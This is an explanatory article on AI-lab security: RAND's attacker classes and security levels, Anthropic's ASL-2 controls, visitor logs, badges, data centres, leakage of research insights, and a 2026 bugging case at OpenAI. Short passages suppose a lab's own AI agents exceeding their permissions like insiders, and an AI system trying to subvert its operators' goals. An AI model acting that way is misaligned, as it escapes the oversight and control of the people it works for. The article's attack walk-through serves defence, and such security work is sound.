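# Physical and information security practices for AI labs: visitor logs, hardware security keys, network monitoring and secure-by-default engineering

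## What an AI lab has to protect, and from whom

Physical and information security at an AI lab protects the buildings, computers and, above all, data that the company needs to build and run its models. An AI lab here means a company that trains frontier models, which match or exceed the most capable models of their time. Most of the security measures are ordinary ones that banks and software firms have long used, such as keeping visitor logs, giving staff small hardware devices for logging in, watching networks for odd traffic and giving engineering tools safe default settings. Security specialists use the word "control" for any technology or rule for people that prevents a breach, detects one or limits the damage. AI labs differ from other firms mainly in one asset, the file of numbers that makes up a trained model, and in how many kinds of people might want it.

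### The assets

Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model without its developer's involvement, usage rules or monitoring. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), a report from a US research organisation that supplies much of the field's vocabulary, concentrates on weights for two reasons. First, they are expensive to produce. Reported training costs were $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids that expense and needs only the model's architecture (its structure before training), which the weights may partly reveal, and enough computing power to run it. Second, weights are easier to guard than most secrets. They run to terabytes, so an unauthorised copy is easier to notice, and few people need to read the whole file because most work with a model goes through software that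 passes inputs in and outputs back. A lab can therefore keep the weights on a few servers, though it cannot seal those servers off completely because customers expect the model to answer them online at any hour.

Algorithmic insights, the methods and know-how that make models better, are spread across code, design documents, chat messages and researchers' heads, and a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen can give one away (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*). A thief who steals model weights gets one working model, but a stolen training method can improve every model the thief trains afterwards, if the thief has the chips, data and engineers to use it.

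Source code lies between the two. A lab can hold the master copy in one place, but engineers read and change the code every day, so partial copies end up on many laptops. Code is also small enough to send out quickly over a connection that would take days to transfer the weights.

Credentials are passwords, cryptographic keys and session tokens (data that keeps a user logged in to a browser or program). Attackers want them for the access they give. A lab can cancel a stolen password within minutes, so it makes sense to design credentials to be hard to steal, short-lived and quick to revoke. A lab has no way to cancel a stolen copy of the model weights, and RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly.

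Customer data, such as the questions and documents that people send to a model, differs from weights and code because the harm from a theft falls largely on the customers. The company can also protect this data by storing less of it and deleting it sooner, which would make no sense for weights or code.

### The attackers

Opportunists look for easy targets by scanning large numbers of companies for known weaknesses, and freely available testing toolkits let people with little skill do the same. Criminal groups are more patient and will break in through a supplier. In 2022 a group called Lapsus$ broke into Okta, a company that manages logins for other firms, and through it gained access to 366 companies. RAND notes that the group had entered Okta through an outside vendor. Competitors may hire hackers, but they can also steal secrets as business partners. The US Department of Justice has accused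 the Chinese firm Huawei of using legitimate dealings with American companies to steal their trade secrets.

Insiders already have a badge and a login, and most of RAND's experts agreed that they were a significant source of risk. Some are angry or want money, some have fallen for a false story, and many make mistakes. An outsider who recruits an employee can hide that they work for a rival or a foreign government, and pretend to represent a cause the employee already believes in. States can do all of this, and can also intercept communications, provide legal cover and use agents they trained long before choosing the target.

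A lab's own AI agents are also possible attackers. Agents are programs in which a model plans a task and carries it out with tools, and labs give them credentials for code and servers. An agent may do things its operators never permitted, and because it holds a valid login, it resembles an insider more than an outside intruder. RAND's 2024 attacker classes cover only people and institutions. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which commits the maker of the Claude models to stronger safeguards as its models become more capable, lists an AI system that tries to subvert its operators' goals as an example of a future risk.

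### RAND's attack vectors, attacker classes and security levels

A company's claim to be "protected against hackers" means little unless the company specifies which hackers. RAND set out to make such claims comparable between companies, drawing on written sources and interviews with 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at frontier AI companies. The result has three parts.

First comes a list of 38 attack vectors, that is, ways to get at the weights, in nine categories:

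- running unauthorised code
- compromising existing credentials
- undermining the access control system
- bypassing that system altogether
- attacks specific to AI
- reaching data or networks that are hard to reach, for instance by wiretap
- unauthorised physical access
- attacks through suppliers
- human intelligence, such as bribery and extortion

Twelve of the 38 belong to the physical and human categories, which is a good reason to treat the reception desk as part of the security system. RAND also warns that strength in one category does not make up for a gap in another. A lab with excellent software security can still lose its model weights if a second copy is unguarded.

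The second part sorts attackers by what they can spend. Each class has one matching security level (SL), which includes all the controls of the levels below it.

| Attacker class | People | Time | Budget | Matching level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amateur attempts | One, with limited expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | SL1 |
| Professional opportunistic efforts | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | SL2 |
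| Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | SL3 |
| Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100, in varied professions | A year | Up to $10 million | SL4 |
| Top-priority operations by the top such institutions | 1,000, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | SL5 |

Insiders are an awkward fit for the third row because they have access but far less money and skill than a syndicate. RAND grouped the two because defending against either takes a similar investment.

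RAND then scored each vector for each class from 1 (up to a 20 percent chance of success) to 5 (more than 80 percent). Social engineering, which means tricking people into giving access, scores 3 even for amateurs and 5 from the third class upwards. Bribery scores 1 for the two weakest classes and 4 for the third. A military takeover of the site scores 1 for everyone except the top class, which gets a 2. The scores describe a single operation against an average technology company with SL1 protection, and "success" means getting a step closer to the weights, which may still be several steps away. If each attempt has a 20 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten independent attempts works is about 89 percent (1 − 0.8¹⁰).

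The scores are rough averages of expert judgements, and most of the experts commented on only a minority of the vectors. They agreed far more about amateurs and criminals than about states, so readers can trust the left-hand columns of the score table more than the right-hand ones.

The third part is the levels themselves, and RAND words the highest one more cautiously than the rest. An SL1 system "can likely thwart" amateurs, and the definitions of SL2 to SL4 use the same phrase for stronger attackers. RAND claims only that an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most top-priority operations, and in 2024 it judged that no company could yet reach that level. It offered the control lists as benchmarks for calibration and explicitly not as a compliance standard.

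### The ASL-2 Security Standard

Anthropic, itself an AI lab, takes a similar approach in its policy. It groups safeguards into AI Safety Level (ASL) standards, with higher standards for models with more dangerous abilities. In version 2.2, effective from 14 May 2025, ASL-2 was the default. Its security section has six items: supply chain, offices, workforce, compartmentalisation, infrastructure and operations. Together, the offices and workforce items cover visitor logs, security keys, network visibility and secure-by-default engineering.

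Under "Offices", Anthropic writes that physical security should include visitor access logs and restrictions that protect on-site assets. Staff should use "advanced authentication like security keys" for highly sensitive interactions. The company should maintain network visibility, which means knowing what devices and traffic are on its network. Its office access controls and communications should "maximize on-site protections".

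"Workforce" covers people and how they work. All employees receive periodic security training on matters such as proper system configuration and strong passwords. The engineering process should include infrastructure and policies that encourage engineers to treat security as a requirement from the first design decision (secure by design) and to build systems that behave safely when no one changes the settings (secure by default). An insider risk programme should tie access to job roles, and the company must have protocols for responding quickly to incidents.

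The public text does not specify which interactions count as highly sensitive, how long the company keeps its visitor log or who looks at it. Two labs could both satisfy the wording even if one were much easier to steal from than the other.

Anthropic's ASL-2 standard aims for a security system that can "likely thwart most opportunistic attackers". This aim is deliberately modest. Opportunists move on when a target takes too much effort, unlike an attacker who has chosen a particular lab and will spend months on it. Anthropic applied ASL-2 to models that, on its own assessment, fell sufficiently short of certain capability thresholds, such as the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use biological or chemical weapons. Past that threshold, the stricter ASL-3 standard applies, which is aimed at organised criminals and corporate spies. In October 2024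 the company narrowed ASL-2 by dropping a commitment to protect against distillation, in which someone trains a new model on another model's answers, saying that models under ASL-2 had not yet reached potentially harmful capabilities.

SL2 is meant to stop much the same attacker, and its benchmark overlaps closely with Anthropic's list. Both include restricted and logged visitor access, hardware security keys for sensitive interactions, visible and trackable network devices, and security by design and by default. RAND adds that the SL2 threat model leaves out insiders, although they are one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. Anthropic's list includes an insider programme, but Anthropic's stated aim for ASL-2 still covers only opportunists. Because ASL-2 is not meant to stop a foreign intelligence service, it should not be faulted for failing to, and compliance with it is not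 evidence that the weights are safe from one.

### Terms that recur

Authentication establishes who someone is, and authorisation determines what they may do. A researcher who authenticates with a security key may still not be authorised to open the store of model weights.

Preventive controls, such as locked doors, stop an act, while detective controls, such as visitor logs and alerts about unusual downloads, reveal one. Detective controls help only if somebody looks at the record and can still respond. Many controls do some of both.

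Least privilege means giving each person and program only the access the job requires. It reduces the blast radius, which is how much an attacker can reach from one compromised account or machine. Anthropic asks for compartmentalisation for the same purpose, with systems segmented so that a break-in on one segment does not give access to the next.

Defence in depth means using several layers of controls so that one can fail without disaster. Two layers that each miss one intrusion in ten will together miss only one in a hundred if they fail independently. But if a single administrator account can switch off both, an attacker who steals that account can disable them together. RAND therefore counts independent layers, from two at SL3 to eight at SL5.

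### One theft, from entry to exit

Suppose a criminal group of the third class wants a lab's model weights. It emails an engineer a link to a copy of the lab's login page. The engineer enters a password and a six-digit code, which the group relays to the real site. If the lab requires hardware security keys, the relay fails because the key's proof of identity is tied to the real site's address.

Next, one of the group comes to the office posing as an air-conditioning technician, hoping to leave a small computer plugged into a network socket. The receptionist has to find an employee who expects the technician, and the visitor log records the time and the name given, which may be false. Access restrictions keep the visitor out of sensitive rooms. If the computer does get plugged in, it should appear as a new device on the lab's list of everything on its network.

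The group then tries an engineer's home computer. RAND describes a real case in which the breach of the password manager LastPass began with media software on an employee's personal computer, more than two years after a fix had come out. The group's malware copies a session token from the home computer, and the security key doesn't prevent this because the engineer has already logged in. A rule allowing only approved devices to connect could still block the intruder.

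Suppose the group gets inside with one engineer's access rights. How far those rights extend depends on how strictly the lab applies least privilege. The group searches the code for passwords left there, but if the lab's tools issue short-lived credentials by default, there should be few to find. It also looks for a forgotten copy of the weights on a test server, which strict rules on copying are meant to prevent. These searches leave traces, and if someone is watching, network monitoring can reveal signs such as an account that suddenly lists thousands of unfamiliar folders.

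The engineer lacks the authorisation the group needs to read the weights in their proper store. Under multi-party authorisation, even a senior researcher's account would not be enough, because a second person must approve the request.

An attacker's last obstacle is getting the data out of the lab's network. Sending two terabytes over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes about four and a half hours. If the lab caps outgoing traffic from those servers at ten megabits per second, the transfer takes eighteen and a half days, which gives the security team time to notice and cut the connection. A hundred megabytes of source code, however, would take only 80 seconds under the same cap.

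An insider already has a real badge, an approved laptop and a valid login, and an AI agent that exceeds its permissions also starts with authorized access. Visitor logs and security keys do little against either, so a lab has to rely on least privilege, approvals, monitoring and limits on outgoing traffic. Even traffic limits are nearly useless against someone trying to steal an algorithmic insight, because a few lines of text fit into any permitted message and a researcher can memorize them.

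## Visitor logs, badges and restricted areas

A visitor log records people without a permanent badge. Employees and other permanent badge holders go through badge readers and locked doors instead, so a lab needs both systems. A common reference for both is *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), a catalogue of coded controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). PE-2 covers who may enter a building, PE-3 covers how to enforce this at the doors, PE-6 covers monitoring for intruders, and PE-8 covers visitor records. A minor release in August 2025 did not change these four controls.

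The catalogue sets out duties but lets each organisation decide many of the details. Under PE-8, an organisation chooses how long to keep its visitor records and how often to review them, so a lab that reviews its log once a year can still comply.

### One visit, step by step

When a technician is coming to service the air conditioning in a lab's office, an employee registers the technician's name, company, purpose and expected arrival time the day before. Reception can then check whoever arrives against those details. If nobody registered the technician, the receptionist has to find a host and should call them on the number in the company directory, since an impostor could supply an accomplice's number.

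At the desk the technician shows identification. An optional addition to PE-2 requires visitors to show two forms of it, such as a passport and a driving licence. Genuine documents only establish the technician's name, so reception staff can phone the air-conditioning company to check that it sent this person today.

The receptionist then fills in the log. NIST lists the usual contents, and each has a use later on.

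| Field | What a reviewer or investigator can do with it |
|---|---|
| Visitor's name and organisation | Find earlier visits by the same person or firm |
| Form of identification, and signature | Judge how well reception checked the name |
| Date, entry time and departure time | Work out who was inside when something happened |
| Purpose of the visit | Notice a visitor in a room that the purpose does not explain |
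| Name and organisation of the person visited | Ask the host what the visitor did |

NIST's list doesn't include a badge number, but adding one is useful because it links the log entry to the doors' electronic records. The temporary badge should be easy to tell from an employee's across a room and open only the doors the visit requires, which is often none. It should also stop working that evening, so that it can't be used later even if nobody reads the log.

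NIST's PE-3 control requires organisations to escort visitors in circumstances that each organisation defines. A visiting technician's escort has to stay in the room, because leaving would give the technician unsupervised access to the network sockets. NIST's measures for protecting cables include locking or disconnecting spare sockets, which limits the damage if the escort does leave. Visitors need escorts in offices without servers too, because they might overhear confidential conversations or read confidential information on a screen.

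When the visit ends, the escort brings the technician back to reception, where the receptionist takes the badge and enters the departure time. A visitor who leaves by a side door skips both steps, and somebody should notice the missing departure time at the next log review.

### Reading the log

A visitor log can deter people who do not want to leave a record of their name and the time of their visit, help investigators work out who was in the building, and expose anomalies to someone who reads it. It does not physically stop anyone, and an intruder with forged papers and a plausible story gets an entry that looks like any other.

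Suppose a security officer reviews the previous day's entries every morning and finds these four:

| Badge | Visitor | In | Out | Badge returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-03 | Manager from a courier firm | 09:05 | 09:40 | Yes |
| V-07 | Job candidate | 10:00 | (blank) | Yes |
| V-11 | Air-conditioning technician | 13:15 | 14:50 | No |
| V-12 | Auditor | 13:30 | 17:10 | Yes |

The job candidate's entry has no exit time, but the candidate returned the badge, so the receptionist probably forgot to record the time. The officer asks the host, finds lobby camera footage of the candidate leaving at 12:20, and corrects the entry, noting who changed it and why.

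The technician's badge is more urgent. The officer cancels it before asking any questions, because it may still open doors. If the door system shows no use after 14:50, the technician most likely drove home with the badge in a pocket. If it shows that V-11 opened a side entrance at 19:42, someone unknown was in the building that evening, and the officer alerts the security incident team. That team can look up which other doors the badge opened, find the camera footage from that time and check whether a new device has appeared on the network. If the badge had expired at 18:00, the side entrance would have stayed shut and the system would have recorded a failed attempt.

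Most missing exit times in a visitor log are harmless, which makes reviewing them tedious. If an office has 60 visitors a day and its receptionists miss 2 percent of exit times, it will have about 300 open entries after a year of 250 working days. Unless someone closes each entry, one for a visitor who stayed behind will look the same as the rest.

The duty to report anomalies is fairly new. Open Security Architecture, an online reference that compares editions of the catalogue, lists it among the changes from the previous revision. Two Texan universities show how organisations fill in the blanks. Under Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *PE-8 Visitor Access Records*, heads of units or their delegates review physical access records "as needed". Under Tarleton State University's *PE-8*, staff report anomalies to the chief information security officer, also as needed. Naming a responsible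 person is useful, but "as needed" allows years to pass without a review, so a lab with valuable secrets should set a fixed interval.

A lab also has to decide how long to keep its records. RAND's *Baseline Security Controls*, a checklist for organisations that build AI systems, recommends keeping camera footage and access logs at computing facilities for 90 days. That is enough for incidents that someone notices within weeks. But the criminal groups in RAND's third attacker class can spend several months on an attack. If such a group sent someone posing as a technician in January to prepare a theft in June, the lab would have deleted the footage and logs of the visit before the theft took place.

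### Badge readers, biometrics and nested areas

When an employee holds a badge to a reader, the reader sends the badge's number to a controller, which checks a list to see whether that badge may open that door at that hour. If so, the controller releases the lock. It should record the badge, the door and the time whether or not it grants access. PE-2 requires the organisation to review the list and remove people who no longer need access, and PE-3 requires it to change keys and combinations when someone loses a key or leaves. Without such reviews, an engineer who moves from model training to marketing may be able to open the server room for years.

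Door records show which badge was used, but someone other than its owner may have used it. RAND therefore recommends a second factor for critical areas, such as a PIN or a biometric, to reduce the risk from copied badges. A fingerprint reader converts features of the finger into a template and compares it with the one recorded when the employee enrolled. Two scans of the same finger are never quite identical, so the reader accepts any sufficiently close match, and the installer sets how close it must be. Setting the threshold too strictly can lock out staff with wet or cut fingers, and setting it too loosely can let strangers in.

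A fingerprint reader is also more likely to admit a stranger if it searches more templates. Suppose a stranger's finger has a 1 in 10,000 chance of matching any given template. If the stranger uses a stolen badge and the reader checks only the badge owner's template, the chance of getting in is 1 in 10,000. If the door doesn't use badges and the reader searches the templates of 2,000 employees, the chance of at least one match is about 18 percent (1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰⁰). Fingerprints are therefore better as an addition to badges than as a replacement for them.

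Some doors come in pairs with a small space between them, and the second opens only after the first has closed. NIST calls this an access control vestibule, and others call it a mantrap. It lets the lab limit how many people enter at once and hold them between the doors while a guard or machine checks their authorisation.

Cameras are mostly useful for later review. NIST treats video surveillance chiefly as a way to record events and does not require anyone to watch it live. The footage can show who was carrying a badge, which door records do not.

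A lab can combine these devices into nested areas, such as a public lobby, then offices, then a floor for one research project, then a server room. Each inner area needs its own authorisation, so a badge stolen from the finance department gets a thief no further than the offices. Nesting also produces better evidence. The suspicious patterns NIST lists under PE-6 include entries outside normal working hours, repeated visits to areas a person does not normally use, stays of unusual length and entries out of sequence. If a badge opens the server room but has not opened the outer door that day, its holder either followed someone in or is using a copy.

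Little is public about which of these devices AI labs use. The best-known account is a July 2025 Financial Times report on OpenAI, which relied on several unnamed people close to the company. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) relays it as fingerprint scans for "sensitive lab access". Wilkins, in *Increasingly Paranoid OpenAI Has Installed Fingerprint Scanners and Airgapped Systems*, instead describes fingerprint controls around the company's offices, along with airlock-like doors and more physical security at its data centres. The difference matters because scanners on a few inner doors would not keep an intruder out of the rest of the building. Neither article states how many doors have scanners or whether staff also need a badge there.

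According to OODA Loop's *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats*, OpenAI had been strengthening its security since 2024 and sped up this work after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a rival model in January 2025. City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle* adds that OpenAI denied the changes were a response to any specific breach.

### How people get past the doors

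The easiest way through a locked door is to follow someone who has just opened it, which security staff call tailgating. It works because most people find it rude to shut a door on somebody whose hands are full. A vestibule that admits one person at a time prevents tailgating but slows entry. If each passage takes eight seconds, 300 people arriving in the morning need 40 minutes to get through one vestibule. Labs therefore have reason to keep vestibules for the inner areas and rely on guards, turnstiles and staff training at the main entrance. Training only helps if junior employees feel able to ask both strangers and vice-presidents to show a badge.

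People lend badges, usually to help a colleague who left one at home, and the door records then show the wrong person. The false record can also be deliberate. In the Google trade-secrets case, US prosecutors alleged that a colleague scanned an engineer's badge at the office while the engineer was in China. Copying a badge is harder to notice because the owner still has the original. Some older cards transmit a fixed number that a thief can read from close by and write to a blank card. Newer cards use a stored secret key to answer a new challenge each time, so replaying a recorded exchange will not open the door.

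Smokers and delivery drivers prop doors open. A sensor can raise an alarm when a door stays open for, say, 30 seconds, but guards soon learn to ignore an alarm that sounds twenty times a day. Moving the smoking area may help more than adding a second sensor.

Cleaners and long-term contractors are a more serious gap. NIST does not count people with permanent credentials as visitors, so a cleaner with a permanent badge never appears in the visitor log. Cleaners work at night, often alone, so the lab loses one of the best warning signs, entry outside office hours. Their employer may also replace them without telling the lab. The lab can require same-day notice of such changes and limit each cleaning badge to certain rooms and hours. For restricted rooms, cleaning during the day with an escort is safer. RAND's checklist also includes training contractors, as well as employees, in the site's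 security rules and incident reporting.

An attacker may target the computer that controls the doors. Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats* lists access control, cooling and fire suppression systems among the simpler equipment whose weaknesses can endanger a whole data centre. Someone who takes over a badge server could authorise a badge, walk in and delete the record. RAND recommends backup storage that nobody can alter, especially for logs, which would preserve evidence of the entry but would not prevent it.

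### The privacy cost

These records contain personal information. Under an optional part of PE-8, organisations limit the personal information in visitor records to what their privacy assessment identifies as necessary. For example, a receptionist can write "passport" in the log without photocopying the passport, so the lab has no copy that could leak.

Leaks of biometric data are especially serious because employees cannot change their fingerprints. Storing each employee's fingerprint template only on their badge avoids a central database, but the lab then has to re-enrol anyone who loses a badge. Door records are also sensitive because, if kept for years, they show when employees arrive, how often they are away and whom they tend to leave with.

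The law may limit how far a lab can monitor its staff. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft for labs that expect attacks from the most capable states, leaves this question open for places with strict rules, and names California and Illinois. Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act restricts how companies collect and keep biometric data.

Keeping entry records longer helps investigators but reduces employees' privacy somewhat, and the best retention period probably differs between doors. A year of records for a server room that 30 people may enter affects far fewer people than a year of records for the front entrance, and investigators are more likely to need the server room records.

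### Data centres

Model weights are mostly stored in data centres, although *Security*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, notes that researchers sometimes still keep them on laptops. As long as they do, restricting access to offices also helps protect the weights.

When several companies share a data centre, each keeps its machines in a cage, a locked enclosure inside the hall, and the racks inside may have their own locks. PE-3's optional additions for this setting include lockable casings, seals that reveal tampering, round-the-clock guards, and exit checks for people removing equipment or data.

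Those exit checks matter because disks fail and technicians replace them. A discarded disk may still hold part of the weights, so RAND's checklist includes secure storage, chain-of-custody tracking and destruction of old hardware. In practice, someone records the disk's serial number when it leaves the rack, each person who holds it, and its destruction. A reviewer can then compare the removal and destruction records. If technicians removed 40 disks in a month and the lab has proof that only 39 were destroyed, the missing disk deserves the same attention as an unreturned badge. RAND also recommends encrypting all stored weights, which makes losing a disk less serious as long as the key was never on it.

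Visiting maintenance staff are difficult to supervise because they have to touch the machines. Their escort needs to know what the job involves. Otherwise, a technician could install an extra component while the escort watches and assumes it is part of the repair.

Labs often do not own the building. RAND's checklist puts badges, guards and cameras under on-premises computing, and its section on cloud computing contains no physical controls. The omission makes some sense because a customer cannot post guards in a cloud provider's building, but a disk stolen from there is just as useful to a thief. RAND's separate list of controls for model weights includes restricted entry, badges, guards and surveillance, with no exemption for the cloud.

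The lab's main tool in that case is the contract. Under a NIST control on purchasing, which Thiergart and colleagues include in their draft, organisations specify in their contracts who is responsible for security. Under another, a main contractor's obligations also apply to its subcontractors. For a lab, the companies involved could include a cloud provider, the landlord and the firm that employs the guards. The contract should state who approves each name on the access list, whether the lab may see the door records, how quickly the provider must report an unexplained entry and who destroys the disks. If it leaves these points out, each company may assume that another is checking.

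Standards for data centres do not yet fully address AI. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI*, a gap analysis from February 2026, advises operators to start from NIST's control set for high-impact systems and document where AI hardware needs different controls. NIST has also drafted guidance on AI data centres, which calls for several layers of protection and sometimes for physically separating systems from other networks, according to the law firm Wiley's summary, *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*.

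### Rooms built to the rules for classified facilities

The strictest public proposal for AI labs comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with security engineers from frontier labs, government specialists and data-centre companies. The group wants labs to be able to reach RAND's highest security level by 2028 or 2029. Thiergart and colleagues published version 0.1 of its standard in March 2026 and put buildings early in the plan because labs cannot add the right walls at short notice.

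The draft takes its rules from Intelligence Community Directive 705, which governs the rooms where US agencies handle their most sensitive intelligence. The draft divides a site into Red Zones, where people and machines may process or store protected information, and Black Zones, which have no network path to it. Every computer that can reach the protected network has to be in a Red Zone, including one in a researcher's office in San Francisco.

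The walls, floor and ceiling of a Red Zone form a continuous barrier that also muffles sound. Windows are forbidden unless a safety code requires them, and any that are installed must not open and must be shielded against radio and optical leaks. Wireless devices are also forbidden, so staff leave their phones outside. Other measures guard against spies reconstructing data from the faint radio signals and power fluctuations that computers produce. The Foundation for American Innovation notes that data-centre standards rarely cover these emissions adequately outside classified settings. Racks that process the most sensitive models have an additional shield, which must weaken signals by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth of their power.

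Every entrance is a vestibule with multi-factor authentication and sensors against tailgating. Only people in the highest of five vetting tiers may enter unescorted, and two authorised people must be present at all times. Everyone else, including vendors and staff one tier below, needs a continuous escort from the top tier and a log of everything they do. Keeping two top-tier people in one room around the clock would take at least nine of them on 40-hour weeks, before holidays and illness (2 × 168 ÷ 40 = 8.4).

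Motion detectors cover the inside, and guards must respond to an alarm within 5 minutes if sensitive material is in the open, or within 15 minutes if it is in approved containers. These times only help if the walls and locks delay an intruder for longer, because a prepared thief could pull a disk from an unlocked rack in well under 5 minutes.

The most important question the draft leaves open is who decides that a room complies. Under the directive, a government body accredits the room. Thiergart and colleagues instead give the job to the company's own chief security officer or site security manager, but they ask whether such self-certification provides meaningful assurance. There is good reason to doubt that it does, because that officer works for the company that paid for the room and wants to use it. The draft also leaves open whether the most sensitive systems need their own rack, room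 or building, and how to separate Red Zones that share power and cooling.

The rules would burden research most, since people who work directly with the protected network would spend their days in a windowless room without a phone. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) focuses on buildings that only run finished models, an easier case because the software is fixed and few people need to go inside. RAND considers such buildings feasible with existing technology, but lists restricted physical access among the constraints that make them unsuitable for general use. It recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

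## Protecting meeting rooms, conversations and internal documents

Researchers share algorithmic insights in meeting rooms, on whiteboards, in chat and in documents that many colleagues can open. Walls and badge readers keep strangers out, but they do little to stop an employee from recording a conversation, a train passenger from reading a researcher's open laptop, or an attacker from breaking into the company's messaging system.

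### Why insights leak

In July 2026 Brass-Gershovich and colleagues adapted RAND's work on model weights to algorithmic insights, with help from 20 experts in AI research and security. They list 44 attack vectors in the same nine categories. Most carry over from the list for weights, and six are new:

- elicitation, which means drawing secrets out of someone in ordinary conversation
- former employees
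- shoulder surfing, or reading a screen over someone's shoulder
- surveillance from outside the building
- surveillance from inside it
- tampering with training data so that a model later gives insights away

Most of the six don't require breaking into a computer, because an insight can be very small. The attention mechanism behind today's language models is a compact idea, and participants in RAND's workshop said an insight like it could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to defend, so a lab can't assume that its best ideas are also the hardest to steal.

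The same insight often exists in several forms, so locking down the code does not protect the design document that describes it. Even if a lab secures both, its researchers can still reveal the insight in conversation at conferences.

From 2012 to 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of language model performance about every eight months. On that trend, a rival who steals eight months of progress can get the same result with about half the computing power. But some secrets are hardly worth guarding, because another company finds the same trick within weeks.

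RAND's experts worried most about people. They thought even amateurs could exploit former employees, exposed passwords and badly configured systems, because these attacks rely on the defender's mistakes. Many leaks happen without an attacker, when an employee says too much to a friend.

### What RAND's lower levels require

The report sets out five insight security levels (ISL1 to ISL5), which use the same scale as SL1 to SL5. Each assumes the lab already has the corresponding controls for weights. A lab may still aim higher for one asset than the other, such as SL4 for its weights and ISL2 for its insights. The additions at the first three levels include the following.

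| Level | Attacker | Measures for devices, documents and talk |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Amateurs | Private copies of AI systems for internal tests; document macros off by default; intrusion detection on important devices |
| ISL2 | Opportunistic professionals | Encrypted disks; no sensitive ideas over insecure channels; research shared only with teams that need it; safe disposal of paper and hardware; exit procedures for leavers; training in discretion |
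| ISL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Sensitivity labels and watermarks; clean desks; limits on copying and screen capture; no personal devices or removable storage for AI research; protection against spying through windows |

ISL2 takes little extra effort because most of it is what a careful software company already does. The hard part is doing it everywhere. ISL3 starts to interfere with researchers' everyday work. They can no longer read a paper draft on a personal tablet or copy a chart to a USB stick for a talk.

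Soundproof rooms, privacy screens and detection of unapproved connected devices are added only at ISL4, the level meant to defend against state attackers. That seems late for a lab worried about insiders, because an employee can carry a cheap recorder in a pocket. Some experts with a background in conventional cybersecurity doubted that the more advanced physical protections were worth the money, while most of those from the intelligence world thought them essential against states.

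### The listening device at OpenAI

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found a recorder hidden in toilet paper and plugged into a USB port on the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. On 9 October the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi national who had worked at the company as an engineer since July 2025. Prosecutors charged him with one count of intercepting oral communications. He has pleaded not guilty, and the allegations remain unproven.

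OpenAI concluded that the recorder had been in place since about 28 September and that its contents were encrypted, according to the Justice Department's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). Staff often used the room to discuss unpublished research, product plans and dealings with governments.

The device used ordinary hardware. The criminal complaint, as summarised in the Los Angeles Times' *Here’s what we know about the man who allegedly bugged an OpenAI* (2026), describes a small microcontroller with a microphone and a detachable camera sensor, a model that sells for $24 on Amazon. OpenAI called the device sophisticated, probably referring to how its builder had set it up. Prosecutors say that a chatbot account belonging to Alfozan's wife was used to ask about recording only when someone speaks, listening live and encrypting the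 memory card. They also say Alfozan altered the device so that no data could pass between it and the television, according to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office was in contact with*.

CBS News' *FBI arrests OpenAI employee for allegedly planting recording device in company offices* reports that the complaint alleges he had also asked an internal productivity tool about meeting rooms, their capacities and calendars, and where executives and outside partners met. Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, citing the Financial Times, identifies the tool as OpenAI's Codex and adds that he asked it about the company's meetings with Saudi officials.

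No camera covered the inside of the room in September, so there is no footage of anyone installing the recorder. According to The Korea Times' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room*, cameras elsewhere in the office showed Alfozan near the room almost a dozen times that month, although he was not authorized to enter it. OpenAI then added a camera inside, which prosecutors say recorded him on 5 October coming in and looking behind the television. The same day, he left a bag unattended in another room. Security staff opened it and found his wallet, his identification and a second, similar recorder.

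OpenAI said it had used its own models to work out where the device came from and which employee had planted it. It also said it had "no indications" that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. That is reassuring, but it does not cover the spoken research ideas and business plans that a microphone in that room would collect.

OpenAI recovered no files from the memory card, but prosecutors said in a 23 November filing that investigators later found hundreds of audio files on Alfozan's personal computer, including dozens of OpenAI meetings and conversations recorded throughout September. They said he had sorted them by date, made AI transcripts of some and apparently uploaded some to the file-sharing service Dropbox. They also reported a photograph on his phone of a confidential document that appeared to set out terms for a partnership with another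 company (*Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says*, The Straits Times, 2026).

Antena 3 reports more than 160 hours of recordings. A device in place from 28 to 30 September could have recorded at most 72 hours. If the figures are right, the recording must have started earlier or involved other devices. The transcripts also matter because anyone can search them for a project's name in seconds, while listening to 160 hours of audio takes four working weeks.

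The case has looked less like espionage as it has gone on. On 19 October Magistrate Judge Alex Tse refused bail, partly because of Alfozan's connections in Saudi Arabia. Metz and Mekelburg's *OpenAI staffer accused of planting recording device in office denied bail* reports that Alfozan and his family had held one-way tickets there for 12 October. In mid-November prosecutors said they knew of no evidence that he had committed espionage, stolen trade secrets or worked for a foreign government. On 24 November Tse ordered his release on a $1 million bond, saying "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now", according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. But at the same hearing a prosecutor said investigators had found trade-secret material on Alfozan's computer.

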